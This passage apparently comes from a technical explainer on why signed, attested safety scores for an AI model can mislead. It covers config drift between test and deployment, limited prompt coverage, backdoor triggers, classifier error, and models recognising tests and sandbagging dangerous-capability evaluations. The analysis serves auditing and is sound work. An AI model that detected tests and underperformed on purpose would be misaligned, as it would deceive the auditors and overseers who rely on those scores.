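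An adapter can change the model's behaviour without changing the base weights or their digest. Tools let the model take actions that it couldn't take during the test. A filter may make the assistant safer than its score indicates, but if the auditor tested the model behind a filter that the provider later removed, the score would overstate the assistant's safety. The serving software might also quantize the weights again as it loads them, as one server did in *AGENTQ*.

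The provider could put all these settings in one file and include its digest in both statements, so that any difference would be visible. But every change to the system prompt would then require a new test, and the answers that tools return would still vary. Spoczynski and Melara describe a related problem with services that combine models, adapters and prompt templates as they run. Current attestation systems can't cover the combination and still check each part efficiently.

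### Why a true score is not proof of safety

A test covers only some of the prompts a model will receive. If a model gave no harmful answer to 500 prompts, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 0.6%. A service that receives 10,000 such prompts a day could then give 60 harmful answers a day. The test result sets no comparable limit for prompts unlike those in the test, such as ones that contain a backdoor's trigger.

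The 2.4% toxicity rate reveals little about how well the model resists attempts to get round its rules, because only 1.78% of the ToxicChat prompts are such attempts, or about nine in a typical sample of 500. An automatic classifier decided which answers were toxic, so the signed score also includes the classifier's mistakes.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Encryption hides the questions from the developer, but the model has to read them, and some are easy to recognise as test questions because of the benchmark's capitalised instruction to answer only A, B, C or D. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test. If the test measures a dangerous ability, such as writing malware, a low score caused by sandbagging could look like evidence of safety, and the TEE would still sign it.

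Auditors can make a test harder to recognise by using realistic insurance claims, with the same system prompt and tools as the finished assistant. This also removes some differences between the test and the service, but auditors still can't be sure that the model treated the test like real work.
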